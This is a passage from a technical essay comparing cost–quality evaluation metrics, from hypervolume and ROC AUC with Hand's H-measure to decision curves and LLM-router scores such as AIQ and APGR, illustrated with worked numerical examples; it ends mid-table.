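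### Hypervolume in the same form

Hypervolume is an R2 utility under the random-budget interpretation. For a budget b, let the scalarised value of a setting be its accuracy if it costs at most b, and 0 otherwise. The user picks the setting with the highest value, and averaging that value over budgets from 0 to r gives the hypervolume divided by r.

Tu and colleagues give a version that works for any number of objectives and uses a relative of the Chebyshev score. Draw a ray from the reference point in a direction that improves every objective, and measure how far it runs before it leaves the dominated region. Tu, Kantas and colleagues (2024), in *Random Pareto front surfaces*, show that these lengths describe the whole frontier. With two objectives, a thin wedge of the region has an area of half the squared length times the angle, so

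hypervolume = the average over directions of (π/4) × length²

For A and B, we measure the saving as a share of 20 cents, so both axes run from 0 to 1. Along the ray where saving and accuracy rise equally, A's region extends to 0.80 on both axes and B's to 0.62. Along the ray where accuracy rises twice as fast as the saving, A's region ends at an accuracy of 0.80 and B's at 0.92. Each ray represents a kind of user, and the squaring gives more weight to users for whom a system does well.

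The shared form also gives these measures diminishing returns, meaning that a new point adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. Suppose a provider can offer only a few of the six settings of A and B, and scores the menu by hypervolume at r = 20. The best single setting is A's (2, 0.74), which scores 13.32. The next choice is B's (10, 0.92), which adds 1.80, whereas A's (4, 0.80) would add 0.96. Once B's setting is included, A's (4, 0.80) adds only 0.36. Choosing the largest gain each time is not always optimal, but diminishing returns guarantee that this method reaches at least 63% of the best possible score for a menu of the same size, provided the scores are never negative.

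### How the reference point and the slope set the rewards

An indicator also fixes an exchange rate between accuracy and cost at each point, and hypervolume's rate varies a good deal. Raising the accuracy of A's top setting by one point adds 0.01 × 16 = 0.16 at r = 20, and taking a cent off its cost adds 0.06. One point of accuracy is therefore worth 2.7 cents there, which is a price of error of 267 cents. At B's top setting the two gains are 0.10 and 0.30, and the implied price is 33 cents. At A's cheapest setting it is 1.7 cents. In general it is

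implied price of error = (gap in cost to the next setting) / (gap in accuracy from the previous setting)

These rates apply to a user with random budgets rather than one with a constant price of error. The user with random budgets gains from extra accuracy only when the budget falls between the costs of this setting and the next.

The best placement of a limited number of settings for hypervolume depends on the slope of the frontier. Between two neighbouring settings, the staircase misses a roughly triangular area below a smooth frontier, equal to about half the slope times the squared gap in cost. The total loss is smallest when these triangles have equal areas, so settings should be closer together where the frontier is steeper, with a density proportional to the square root of the slope. On the smooth frontier used earlier, with accuracy 1 − 0.5/cost, this means equal ratios between neighbouring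 costs. With many settings between 1 and 10 cents, about half would lie below 3.2 cents, whereas none of the ten evenly spaced prices do.

Wagner, Trautmann and Brockhoff (2013) report in *Preference Articulation by Means of the R2 Indicator* that R2 with evenly spread weights concentrates points towards the centre of the frontier more than hypervolume does. They also show that a user can change where R2 concentrates points by moving the ideal point, narrowing the range of weights or bunching the weights towards the extremes.

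The reference point mostly affects the ends of the frontier. In the hypervolume formula, r appears only in the term for the most expensive setting, so a distant reference point rewards accuracy at that setting and little else. Pang and Ishibuchi tested reference points of 1.1, 1.5 and 2 on every objective in three-objective problems, where the frontier is a surface. On a triangular frontier, the choice hardly changed which points maximise hypervolume. On an upside-down triangle, 1.1 spread the points over the whole frontier, while 2 pushed many of them to the edges. With five objectives, 1.1 was too close for the points to reach the edges, so no single value suits every problem.

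There is no single convention for setting the reference point. *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* (2026), a comparison of optimisers for engineering design, sets it at 1.1 times the worst value of each objective in its main runs. *On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* builds a frontier by random sampling, so that weak algorithms still score above zero, and sets the reference point a tenth of the frontier's range beyond its worst value. Applying the second rule to the pooled frontier of A and B gives a reference point of 10.9 cents and an accuracy of 0.568, so B's best setting adds a strip less than a cent wide to the hypervolume.

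| Choice | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference cost 20 cents, accuracy 0 | 14.88 | 14.42 |
| Reference cost 25 cents, accuracy 0 | 18.88 | 19.02 |
| Reference cost 20 cents, accuracy 0.70 | 1.68 | 2.20 |
| Reference cost 10.9 cents, accuracy 0.568 | 1.98 | 0.63 |

The third row represents a buyer who has no use for a system below 70% accuracy, and there B wins at 20 cents. In the fourth, A's score is three times B's. A rule of this kind suits its original purpose of checking how well algorithms cover a frontier, but it assumes that failing to meet a requirement costs little more than the most expensive setting. Like rescaled weights, it also makes the result depend on which other systems are included. If a third system has a setting that costs a dollar, 1.1 times the worst cost is 110 cents, and B beats A by 97.2 to 86.9. The engineering comparison avoids this by fixing its rule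 before the final runs and keeping the reference point the same when it adds further optimisers.

### Weighted hypervolume and stated preferences

Since hypervolume always contains a preference, a user may as well choose it. The weighted hypervolume does this with a density over goals, a function that is high where meeting a goal matters most:

weighted hypervolume = ∫ (weight at z) × (1 if the set meets goal z, otherwise 0) dz

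When the weight function integrates to one, the weighted hypervolume is the probability that the set meets a goal drawn from that density. Auger and colleagues propose two families of densities, an exponential one that emphasises low values of a chosen objective and a bell-shaped one around a point the user would like to reach.

An exponential distribution of budgets removes the need for a sharp cut-off at r, because large budgets become steadily less likely instead of impossible. Suppose the mean budget is m cents and required accuracy is uniform between 0 and 1. At m = 10, A meets 69.8% of goals and B meets 64.3%. At m = 20, A meets 74.7% and B meets 75.6%. They tie when m is about 18. A buyer may find an average budget easier to defend than a reference point.

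*Preference-Shaped Expected Hypervolume and R2 Improvement* (Emmerich, 2026) classifies such adjustments by their effect on the geometry. If the weight is a function of cost times a function of accuracy, the weighted hypervolume equals an ordinary hypervolume on stretched axes. For example, using a logarithmic cost axis is equivalent to weighting each budget by 1/cost. This moves the tie between A and B from $0.238 to $2.82, so measuring area on a log-scale plot implies a much stronger preference for cheap systems. Users can also set the stretch by choosing an aspiration level, at which they are fully satisfied, and a reservation level, at which satisfaction falls to zero.

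Emmerich proves that weighted hypervolume is strictly compliant exactly when its weight is positive almost everywhere inside the reference point. If a buyer gives no weight to budgets above 10 cents, adding a 15-cent setting with 97% accuracy to B would not change its weighted hypervolume. This is correct for that buyer, who would never use the setting, but a public benchmark with the same weights would not reflect an improvement that matters to buyers with larger budgets.

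Another adjustment changes the dominance relation to a cone order, which counts a move as an improvement if its direction lies within a chosen range. This lets the user limit how much cost an extra point of accuracy can justify. Suppose a buyer knows only that their price of error is between 10 and 40 cents. Because utility is linear in the price, one setting beats another throughout that range if it has the higher utility at both ends. A's (4, 0.80) has utilities of 4 and 28 cents, and B's (10, 0.92) has −0.8 and 26.8. A's (2, 0.74) beats B's other two settings in the same way, so A dominates B under this order and the buyer doesn't need an indicator. Emmerich shows that hypervolume under a cone order is ordinary hypervolume after a linear change of coordinates.

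Emmerich proves that no weighting of goals turns hypervolume into the exact R2. The proof uses a point that ties with the reference point on one objective and beats it on the other. If the reference is 20 cents and an accuracy of 0, a system with 90% accuracy at exactly 20 cents dominates a region with no width, so its hypervolume is zero under any such weighting. It still improves R2, because users who care mainly about accuracy are better off with it. R2 measures an area on a different plot, with the weights on the objectives along one axis and the smallest shortfall on the other.

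### When the ranking changes with the indicator

*Dominance Move* (2017) uses a small invented example to show that moving the reference point can reverse the ranking of two sets. With the point at (11, 9), the first set scores 44 and the second 40. At (10, 11), the scores are 48 and 49. Ishibuchi (2022) found that different reference points also give different results in comparisons of real algorithms, and that newer test problems produced results totally different from those reported for the two standard suites.

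Tanabe and Li measured how much the choice of indicator matters. They took six algorithms that search for solutions near a point chosen by the user and ran each one 31 times on a two-objective test problem. They then ranked the algorithms by their average score on each of 16 indicators: hypervolume, IGD and 14 designed to take the user's point into account.

| Algorithm | Ranked first | Ranked last |
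|---|---|---|
| g-NSGA-II | 9 | 1 |
| PBEA | 4 | 3 |
| MOEA/D-NUMS | 3 | 3 |
| R-NSGA-II | 1 | 5 |
| r-NSGA-II | 1 | 0 |
| R-MEAD2 | 0 | 4 |

(The first-place column adds up to 18 because three algorithms tied on one indicator.) Tanabe and Li conclude that any of the algorithms could come out best or worst depending on the indicator. The table doesn't fully support this, since r-NSGA-II never ranks below fourth and R-MEAD2 never above third, although R-MEAD2 did come first on another problem. Even so, g-NSGA-II ranked first on more than half of the indicators and last on the one that ranked R-NSGA-II first.

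Most of the disagreement arises because the algorithms interpret "near the desired point" differently. Some look for the frontier points closest to the desired point, some for those with the smallest Chebyshev score, and others for every point that dominates the desired point or is dominated by it. Each indicator rewards one of these regions, so an algorithm tends to win on the indicators that share its interpretation. It therefore makes sense to decide which region the user wants before choosing an algorithm or an indicator. The experiment doesn't show that indicators are arbitrary once that decision is made.

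In addition to hypervolume, *When the implementation matters more than the algorithm* uses a test that needs no region or weights. The paper's optimisation problem has energy demand, overheating and daylight as objectives. The test sets nine targets by combining three limits on overheating with three minimum levels of daylight. For each target, it records the lowest energy demand among the designs that meet it, or a miss if none does. For A and B, the same test could record the lowest cost of reaching 60%, 75% and 90% accuracy. A costs 1 cent at 60% and 4 cents at 75% but misses 90%, while B costs 4, 10 and 10 cents. Hypervolume averages over these requirements and others, but it replaces the miss with a 20-cent penalty.

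## The area under the ROC curve and the error costs it assumes

Hypervolume needs a reference point because cost has no natural upper limit. The area under a binary classifier's ROC curve doesn't need one, since both axes are rates between 0 and 1. But the statistician David Hand showed that this area still depends on assumptions about how bad each kind of error is, and that these assumptions differ from one classifier to the next.

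### Detection rates and false alarms

Suppose a classifier screens people for a disease by giving each person a score and raising an alarm if the score is above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of ill people who get an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy people who do. Lowering the threshold raises both. The receiver operating characteristic curve, or ROC curve, plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It works like an accuracy–cost frontier with false alarms as the cost, and it runs from (0, 0), where the classifier never raises an alarm, to (1, 1), where it always does.

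Two invented classifiers have one useful threshold each. Classifier P reaches the point (0.1, 0.6), so it detects 60% of ill people and alarms 10% of healthy ones. Classifier Q reaches (0.4, 0.95). Straight lines join each point to the two corners, because a user can mix the classifier with a rule that always or never raises an alarm. For a curve of this shape,

area = (1 + detection rate − false-alarm rate) / 2

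which gives 0.750 for P and 0.775 for Q, so Q ranks higher. (AUC, for area under the curve, is the usual abbreviation.) The area is also the chance that a random ill person has a higher score than a random healthy one, counting ties as half. And it is the average detection rate for a user whose limit on the false-alarm rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, much like the random budgets behind hypervolume.

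What a user loses from errors depends on their costs and on how common the disease is. If p is the share of people who are ill, the expected loss per person is a weighted sum of the two error rates:

loss = p × (1 − detection rate) × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose 10% of people are ill and a miss costs as much as five false alarms. P's average loss per person, measured in false alarms, is 0.1 × 0.4 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.29, and Q's is 0.1 × 0.05 × 5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.385. P is better here, although the area under its curve is smaller. P remains better when a miss costs between 1.5 and 7.7 false alarms, and Q is better between 7.7 and 108. Outside both ranges, the user should ignore both classifiers.

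### Hand's objection

Crossing curves are common, and they were a known weakness of the area long before Hand (2009), in *Measuring classifier performance*, raised a more basic one. His user knows the error costs when using the classifier and picks the threshold with the lowest loss. Let c be the cost of a miss as a share of the two costs added together, so that c = 5/6 when a miss costs five false alarms. An evaluator who doesn't know c can average the lowest loss over a distribution of c. Hand proved that one particular distribution gives

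average lowest loss = 2p(1 − p) × (1 − AUC)

with the two costs scaled to add up to one. Ranking by area is therefore the same as ranking by this average. The trouble is that the distribution comes from the classifier's own scores. Each straight segment of an ROC curve corresponds to the cost ratio at which its two ends tie, and the weight on that ratio is the share of people whose scores fall in the segment. For P and Q, with 10% of people ill, the weights are as follows.

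| Classifier | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1.5 | 15% |
| P | 20.25 | 85% |
| Q | 3.8 | 45.5% |
| Q | 108 | 54.5% |

Comparing the areas therefore means judging P mostly by its loss when a miss is as bad as about 20 false alarms, and Q mostly by its loss when a miss is as bad as 108. If a classifier has only one threshold, all the weight falls on ratios like these, at which it only ties with always or never raising an alarm, and none falls on the ratios at which the classifier is useful.

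Hand's remedy is the H-measure, which uses the same distribution of c for every classifier. His default density is 6c(1 − c), which peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at the extremes. The average loss L then becomes a score between 0 and 1:

H = 1 − L / (average loss of a classifier that can't tell the classes apart)

With 10% of people ill, P scores 0.139 and Q 0.056, which reverses the ranking by area. Hand also found a reversal between two classifiers on real data about bank customers. One had an area of 0.567 and an H of 0.038, and the other had 0.591 and 0.035. Both classifiers are barely better than chance and the data set is small, so the example shows that reversals can happen but not that they are frequent.

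Hand admits that the default density is arbitrary, and compares choosing one to choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics. A follow-up, *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (2012), changed the default for unbalanced classes. The new density peaks where the ratio of the two error costs is the inverse of the ratio of class sizes. When 10% of people are ill, for example, the peak is where missing an ill person has nine times the cost of a false alarm. P still beats Q under this density. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) report that the H-measure has been widely adopted.

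### Fixing the costs or fixing the false-alarm rate

The area under the ROC curve treats all classifiers alike in one respect, because it averages over the same range of false-alarm rates for each. Hand points out that, except in special cases, an evaluator can't keep both the distribution of false-alarm rates and the distribution of costs the same for all classifiers. He chooses to fix the distribution of costs because he regards costs as part of the problem and the false-alarm rate as the user's choice.

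This is again the choice between a price and a budget, and a user with a real limit on alarms may reasonably disagree with him. Suppose a clinic can examine only a certain share of people, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The average share of ill people it finds is p/2 + (1 − p) × AUC, or 72.5% with P and 74.8% with Q, so the area is the right measure for that clinic. But few clinics could examine everyone. A clinic that can examine 15% of people finds 60% of the ill with P and only 31% with Q, because Q raises an alarm for 45.5% of people and the clinic must choose among them at random.

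Hand's objection also applies to hypervolume. If users can mix settings, the area under System A's frontier depends on its utility at prices of error of 7.1 and 33.3 cents, where its best setting changes. System B's area depends on its utility at 21.4 cents, where its own best setting changes. (Both areas also include terms for the two ends of the frontier.) The two areas are comparable as averages over budgets, but not as averages over prices, because each system's average uses different prices.

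### The reply from Flach and colleagues

In *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (2011), Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri accept Hand's mathematics but reject his assumption that users choose the best threshold. They think this is too optimistic, since many users know nothing about ROC curves and the best threshold on one data set may not be the best on the next. They instead assume that the user picks a person at random from the data and uses that person's score as the threshold.

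They combine the costs with the frequency of illness in a single number, the skew:

skew = p × cost of a miss / (p × cost of a miss + (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm)

If the skew is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the expected loss is (1 − AUC)/2 + 1/4, where 1 means getting everything wrong. This is 0.375 for P and 0.3625 for Q. Neither the distribution of the skew nor that of the threshold favours a classifier, since the skew is uniform and each person's score in the data is equally likely to be the threshold. The area therefore ranks classifiers coherently for this user.

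The argument is correct, but it assumes a strange user, whose threshold has no connection to the costs. Even with a perfect classifier, this user has an average loss of 0.25. Someone with no classifier, who raises an alarm on every case when the skew is above one half and on none otherwise, has the same average loss.

*Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) shows that the expected loss is also a linear function of the area for a more plausible kind of user, who matches the share of alarms to the costs and raises more alarms as misses become more costly. This method always does better than picking the share of alarms at random. With equal numbers of ill and healthy people, a perfect classifier has an average loss of 1/12 when the share is matched to the costs and 1/4 when it is picked at random.

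The two sides therefore disagree about how people set thresholds, which one could observe. Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) recommend applying the threshold methods that suit what the user will know about the costs, then comparing the expected losses. That seems better than defending one metric for everybody. A bank that recalculates its thresholds every month is close to Hand's user, and a hospital that copies a threshold from a published paper is closer to Flach's.

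### Cost curves

An evaluator can also plot the loss against the skew and leave the choice of costs to the reader. Drummond and Holte (2005), in *Cost Curves*, proposed this as an alternative to ROC plots. They divide the loss by its largest possible value, which gives

normalised loss = skew × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − skew) × false-alarm rate

Each ROC point becomes a straight line of loss against skew. P's line rises from 0.1 at a skew of 0 to 0.4 at a skew of 1, and Q's falls from 0.4 to 0.05. Never raising an alarm gives a line from 0 to 1, and always raising one gives a line from 1 to 0. A classifier's cost curve is the lowest of its available lines at each skew. P has the lowest loss between skews of 0.14 and 0.46, and Q between 0.46 and 0.92. In the earlier example, a miss counts as much as five false alarms and the skew is 0.36. P's loss there is 0.207 and Q's is 0.275.

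The plot makes it easy to see when a classifier isn't worth using. Drummond and Holte approximately reproduced part of a published comparison of decision trees trained on sonar data, some of them with extra copies of the examples from one class. The original comparison tested error costs in ratios of 1:1, 2:1, 5:1 and 10:1. The trees trained on extra copies beat the two trivial rules only at skews between 0.28 and 0.75. The 5:1 and 10:1 ratios fell outside that range, so one of the trivial rules would have done better there.

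The area under a cost curve is the average loss when all skews are equally likely. It is 0.181 for P, 0.164 for Q and 0.25 with no classifier, so Q is best on this measure. Flach and colleagues show that the H-measure is this area, rescaled, with the cost share c in place of the skew and Hand's density in place of a uniform one. They don't think either change is better justified than the original.

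The switch from skew to cost share matters most for P and Q. With 10% of people ill, a miss counts as much as nine false alarms at a skew of one half, but only as much as one at a cost share of one half. An average centred on a skew of one half therefore gives misses much more weight than false alarms, which favours Q. If half the people are ill, the skew and the cost share are the same, and even the H-measure ranks Q first, by 0.377 to 0.309.

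### Net benefit

Medical researchers plot much the same information as decision curves, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). The method starts from the threshold probability t, the lowest chance of disease at which a patient would want treatment. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives t from the gain G from treating an ill person and the harm H from treating a healthy one. Treatment is worthwhile if its expected gain exceeds its expected harm, so t = H / (H + G). If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, t is 1/6.

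Net benefit is the share of true alarms minus the share of false alarms, with each false alarm converted into true alarms at the odds of t:

net benefit = p × detection rate − (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × t / (1 − t)

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to a wine importer's profit, with t/(1 − t) as the exchange rate. Their example is a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer. That is a threshold of 10%, or odds of 1:9, so the doctor treats missing a cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefits of P and Q, with 10% of people ill, are as follows.

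| Threshold probability | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | P | Q | Treat everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.050 | 0.055 | 0 |
| 16.7% | 5 | 0.042 | 0.023 | −0.080 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.038 | 0.005 | −0.125 |

Treating no one always has a net benefit of zero. At a threshold of 16.7%, P has the same net benefit as a test that finds 4.2 ill people per hundred people tested, with no false alarms. The lines for P and Q cross at a threshold of 11.5%, which is the same tie as before, where a miss is as bad as 7.7 false alarms.

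Vickers and colleagues recommend the model with the highest net benefit over the range of reasonable thresholds. In the biopsy example they stop at 20%, because they think no patient or doctor should demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy. *Development and validation of a machine learning model predicting post-tonsillectomy hemorrhage* gives a similar reason for using thresholds of 5% to 20%, which are above the usual 0.8% to 3.5% rate of bleeding after tonsil surgery but below the level at which doing nothing would be unreasonable.

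Net benefit also assumes a different user from Hand's, one who takes the predicted probabilities at face value. Suppose P assigns a risk of 40% to the people it flags and 4.7% to the rest, which is correct when 10% of people are ill. If a programming error divides every probability by ten, the area stays at 0.750 because the order of the scores hasn't changed. But a patient with a threshold of 10% who is told their risk is 4% will decline the biopsy, and P's net benefit falls from 0.050 to zero. A user who instead chose the threshold again on new data would lose nothing.

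A later article on confidence intervals, also called *Decision curve analysis*, describes a real case of this conflict. One of two models for predicting prostate cancer had the larger area, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, meaning its probabilities didn't match the actual frequencies of cancer. The areas alone don't show which model a clinic should use.

### Which metrics papers report

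Decision curves have become common in medicine. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* found more than 3,400 PubMed results for the term in 2022, and notes that the TRIPOD guidelines for reporting prediction models recommend the method. Machine-learning researchers mostly use other metrics. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (general machine learning), FAccT (fairness) and CHIL (health). Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, 55.8% at ICML and 61.3% at FAccT reported accuracy. At CHIL, 78.8% reported the ROC area and 33.6% reported accuracy.

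Accuracy is the special case in which a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. With 10% of people ill, P has an accuracy of 87% and Q 63.5%, but never raising an alarm would give 90%. Ranking by accuracy would therefore favour never raising an alarm, which ranking by ROC area at least avoids.

Flores and colleagues argue that most real decisions are independent of each other, with uncertain costs, and that neither accuracy nor the ROC area suits them. They recommend the area when a quota of uncertain size limits the number of alarms. They have better evidence for which metrics papers use than for the mismatch between those metrics and the decisions. They checked a handful of papers by hand and found that the model reported accuracy and the areas reliably. Results from a second, stronger model suggested that nearly all the decisions were independent, but the paper's summary omits this because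 judging independence took more complex reasoning.

### Averaging over a bounded range of thresholds

For independent decisions with uncertain costs, Flores and colleagues turn to the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for ill, 0 for healthy). It equals twice the average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, if users act on the probabilities and the two error costs add up to one. That range includes thresholds no doctor would use, which earlier critics saw as a reason to prefer net benefit. Flores and colleagues instead limit the range to thresholds between a and b:

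average loss = [mean of (y − clip(s))² − mean of (y − clip(y))²] / (2(b − a))

Here y is the outcome, s the predicted probability, and clip moves any value outside the range to the nearer limit. (They print the formula without the 2, which doesn't affect rankings.)

They tested the idea on four models that predict breast cancer, which doctors use to decide whether to offer the preventive drug tamoxifen. Guidelines and researchers have put the risk threshold for offering it at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. One of the models had been tuned to a threshold of 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than the others', at 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of them. Over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its loss was the lowest, at 0.000545 against 0.000662, a difference of about 18%. Its ROC area of 0.591 ranked third. The result held under moderate changes to the limits of the range, though it isn't surprising that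 a model tuned to 2% does well near 2%.

Whether P or Q is better depends on the limits of the threshold range. With thresholds spread evenly from 5% to 20%, as in the tonsil study, P's average loss is 0.0463 and Q's is 0.0494, so P is better. If the upper limit is 15%, the losses are 0.0450 and 0.0405, so Q is better.

Even when the limits are fixed, the result can depend on how the thresholds are spread between them. Flores and colleagues also offer a bounded version of log loss, another common score for probabilities. It spreads the log odds of the threshold evenly, which gives more weight to low thresholds. From 5% to 20%, P's average loss on this score is 0.0455 and Q's is 0.0442, so Q wins over the same range in which P won before. A doctor who can say only that the right threshold is between 5% and 20% therefore doesn't have enough information to choose between them.

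## Area under the cost–quality curve for language-model routers

Routers pick a model for each query in advance. Most have a setting that controls how readily they pick an expensive model, and varying it traces out a frontier. Researchers usually compare these frontiers by the area under them, a calculation that resembles hypervolume but allows mixing.

### How the area is calculated

*RouterBench* (Hu, Bieker and colleagues, 2024) proposed Average Improvement in Quality (AIQ), a score that several later papers adopted. The benchmark stores the answers of 11 models to questions from eight datasets, with the cost and score of each answer, so researchers can test a router without calling any model. Computing AIQ takes four steps.

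1. Sweep the router's setting. Their own routers predict each model's chance of answering a query well and pick the model with the highest λ × chance − cost. Here λ is the user's willingness to pay, which is the price of error. Each λ gives one operating point.
2. Take the convex hull of the points, and keep accuracy level wherever spending more would lower it.
3. Extend the hull to a cost range that all the routers share. At the top, accuracy stays flat, since an operator can always waste money (for example, by calling the model several times and keeping the last answer). At the bottom, the router mixes with a "null router" that costs nothing and gets nothing right.
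4. Average the height of the hull over the range:

AIQ = 1 / (c_max − c_min) × ∫ from c_min to c_max of (hull accuracy at cost c) dc

Despite its name, AIQ is an average accuracy and not an improvement over anything.

System A's hull runs through its three settings and stays at 0.80 from 4 cents upward. System B's hull is a straight line from (1, 0.50) to (10, 0.92), because mixing beats its middle setting. Over a range of 1 to 10 cents, the scores are

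- System A: (0.67 × 1 + 0.77 × 2 + 0.80 × 6) / 9 = 0.779
- System B: (0.71 × 9) / 9 = 0.710

Extending the range to 25 cents adds a 15-cent stretch where A stays at 0.80 and B at 0.92. A then scores 0.792 and B 0.841, so B wins. The two tie when the range ends at 15.2 cents.

Hypervolume with mixing gives a tie at the same cost. Under ordinary hypervolume the tie is at 23.8 cents, because that measure leaves out what B gains from mixing.

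### What the cost range assumes about the buyer

Like hypervolume, AIQ describes a user whose budget is equally likely to be anywhere in the range and who has no use for unspent money.

The second assumption fails for the earlier buyer with a price of error of 30 cents, who is better off with A's 2-cent setting than with B's 10-cent one. This remains true if the buyer has 25 cents to spend, but AIQ over 1 to 25 cents favours B. The routers in *RouterBench* use a price of error to choose models, but AIQ discards that price and averages quality over budgets.

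Lai, Chen and Ye (2026), in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, found that several routers send nearly every query to GPT-4 once the budget allows it, even though a router that knew the results in advance would use GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. On 94.7% of the test queries from RouterBench, the affordable models included two with different prices that did equally well. AIQ penalises this waste because it is calculated from what the router actually spends. But the penalty applies only at budgets too small to cover the waste. At larger budgets, a wasteful router scores the same as an efficient one of equal quality.

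A linear cost axis also gives most of the weight to large budgets. On MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, running all the questions cost $0.08 with the cheapest model, Mistral 7B, $0.33 with Yi 34B and $4.09 with GPT-4. The interval from Yi to GPT-4 covers 94% of the cost range, so AIQ depends little on how well a router performs at small budgets.

### A logarithmic cost axis

As with hypervolume, a logarithmic cost axis gives more weight to small budgets. On MMLU, it reduces the interval between Yi and GPT-4 to 64% of the cost range.

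| Range and axis | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 cents, linear | 0.779 | 0.710 |
| 1 to 25 cents, linear | 0.792 | 0.841 |
| 1 to 10 cents, logarithmic | 0.748 | 0.636 |
| 1 to 25 cents, logarithmic | 0.763 | 0.717 |

With a logarithmic axis, A still wins at 25 cents, and the tie moves from 15.2 to about 87 cents. The right axis depends on the users. If they range from hobbyists to banks, their budgets probably differ by factors rather than fixed amounts, and a logarithmic axis describes them better. *RouterArena* (2025), a router leaderboard, also measures cost on a logarithmic scale, using base 2, to separate the cheaper routers.

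Anyone who uses a logarithmic cost axis should calculate the hull in cents first, because mixing two settings gives a straight line in cents but a curve on a logarithmic plot. At 3.16 cents, a straight line drawn on the logarithmic plot between B's outer settings gives 71% accuracy, but mixing those settings achieves only 60%.

### The baseline that ignores the query

Hu, Bieker and colleagues also proposed a baseline called the Zero router, which is the convex hull of the single models. For a given budget, it mixes two of them regardless of the query. They count a router as significant only if it outperforms this baseline.

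The test is strict. On MMLU, the hull runs from Mistral 7B (56.2%) through Mixtral 8x7B (73.3%) and Yi 34B (74.3%) to GPT-4 (82.8%). Its AIQ between the cheapest and the most expensive model is 0.779. An ideal router, which picks the cheapest of the models that do best on each query, does much better than the hull, getting 95.7% right for $0.30, less than Yi alone costs.

The first two routers that Hu, Bieker and colleagues tested achieved little of that possible improvement, and neither beat the baseline significantly overall. One looked up how each model had done on the 40 most similar training questions, and the other was a small neural network. Both had a higher AIQ than the baseline on MMLU and Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They were about level with it on HellaSwag (choosing how a passage ends) and GSM8K (school mathematics), and worse on ARC-Challenge (school exam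 questions) and MBPP (short programs).

Cascades did much better, but they had the artificial advantage of a simulated judge that was given the correct verdict on each answer and reversed it at a fixed rate. With an error rate of up to 10%, the cascades beat the baseline by a wide margin on MMLU, MBPP and GSM8K. Above 20%, their performance could fall quickly.

All the routers clearly beat the baseline on one more dataset, 800 queries from users of a search company. Only some of the models could search the web, and the routers used clues such as "2024" in a query to send it to one of those. Routing seems to help most when models have different kinds of abilities and the query indicates which kind is needed.

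### Counting calls instead of dollars

Ong, Almahairi and colleagues (2024), in *RouteLLM*, studied routers that choose between one strong model and one weak one. They measure cost as the share of queries that go to the strong model, and quality as the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (router's quality − weak model's quality) / (strong model's quality − weak model's quality)

The average performance gap recovered (APGR) is the performance gap recovered (PGR) averaged over all shares of calls to the strong model from 0 to 100%, approximated with ten shares. Random routing scores about 0.5. The call-performance threshold, CPT(x%), is the smallest share of calls to the strong model that recovers x% of the gap.

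RouteLLM trained four routers on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, then trained them again with extra data. For MMLU, the extra data was about 1,500 questions from the benchmark's own validation set. For the other two benchmarks, it was about 120,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. The strong model was GPT-4 and the weak model was Mixtral 8x7B.

| Benchmark | Random routing | Four routers, votes only | Four routers, extra data |
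|---|---|---|---|
| MT Bench (conversation) | 0.500 | 0.391 to 0.610 | 0.679 to 0.802 |
| MMLU | 0.500 | 0.473 to 0.524 | 0.572 to 0.603 |
| GSM8K | 0.497 | 0.438 to 0.475 | 0.531 to 0.622 |

On GSM8K, all four routers did worse than random routing until they had the extra training data. The best result was on MT Bench, where one router closed half the gap between Mixtral and GPT-4 by sending 13.4% of calls to GPT-4, compared with 49% for random routing. But that gap is small. Closing half of it gives a score of 8.8, and GPT-4 alone scores 9.3, so Mixtral must score about 8.3.

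If every query costs the same on a given model, total cost rises linearly with the share of calls sent to the strong model. APGR is then the router's average quality over the range of costs between the two models, rescaled so that the weak model is 0 and the strong one is 1. It differs from this average when a router sends the longest queries to the strong model, because a tenth of the calls could then make up half of the bill.

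Measuring cost by the share of calls sent to the strong model also leaves out the price difference between the models. GPT-4 cost about 100 times as much per token as Mixtral, so sending it 13.4% of the calls costs about 14% of what using GPT-4 throughout would. If the weak model cost half as much as the strong one, the same share would cost 57%, but APGR and CPT would not change.

APGR can't compare systems built on different models. Suppose systems A and B each route between their own cheapest and most expensive settings. In both, the middle setting lies a third of the way up the cost range, but A's recovers 70% of its accuracy gap and B's only 29%. A scores 0.683 and B scores 0.476, slightly worse than random routing. No choice of cost range can reverse this ranking, because APGR measures each system relative to its own cheapest and most expensive settings. B's 12-point accuracy advantage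 at the most expensive setting doesn't affect the score.

Feng, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *IPR*, which describes a commercial router at Amazon, went back to dollars. Their score is called Bounded-ARQGC, for average response quality gain under cost:

Bounded-ARQGC = ∫ from 0 to 1 of (Q(α) − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) dα

Q(α) is the average quality at a budget of α times the cost of always using the most expensive model. Q_min and Q_max are the quality of the cheapest model and the best model, respectively. An automated scoring model graded the answers. The table shows the results for three families of models.

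| Router | Claude | Llama | Nova |
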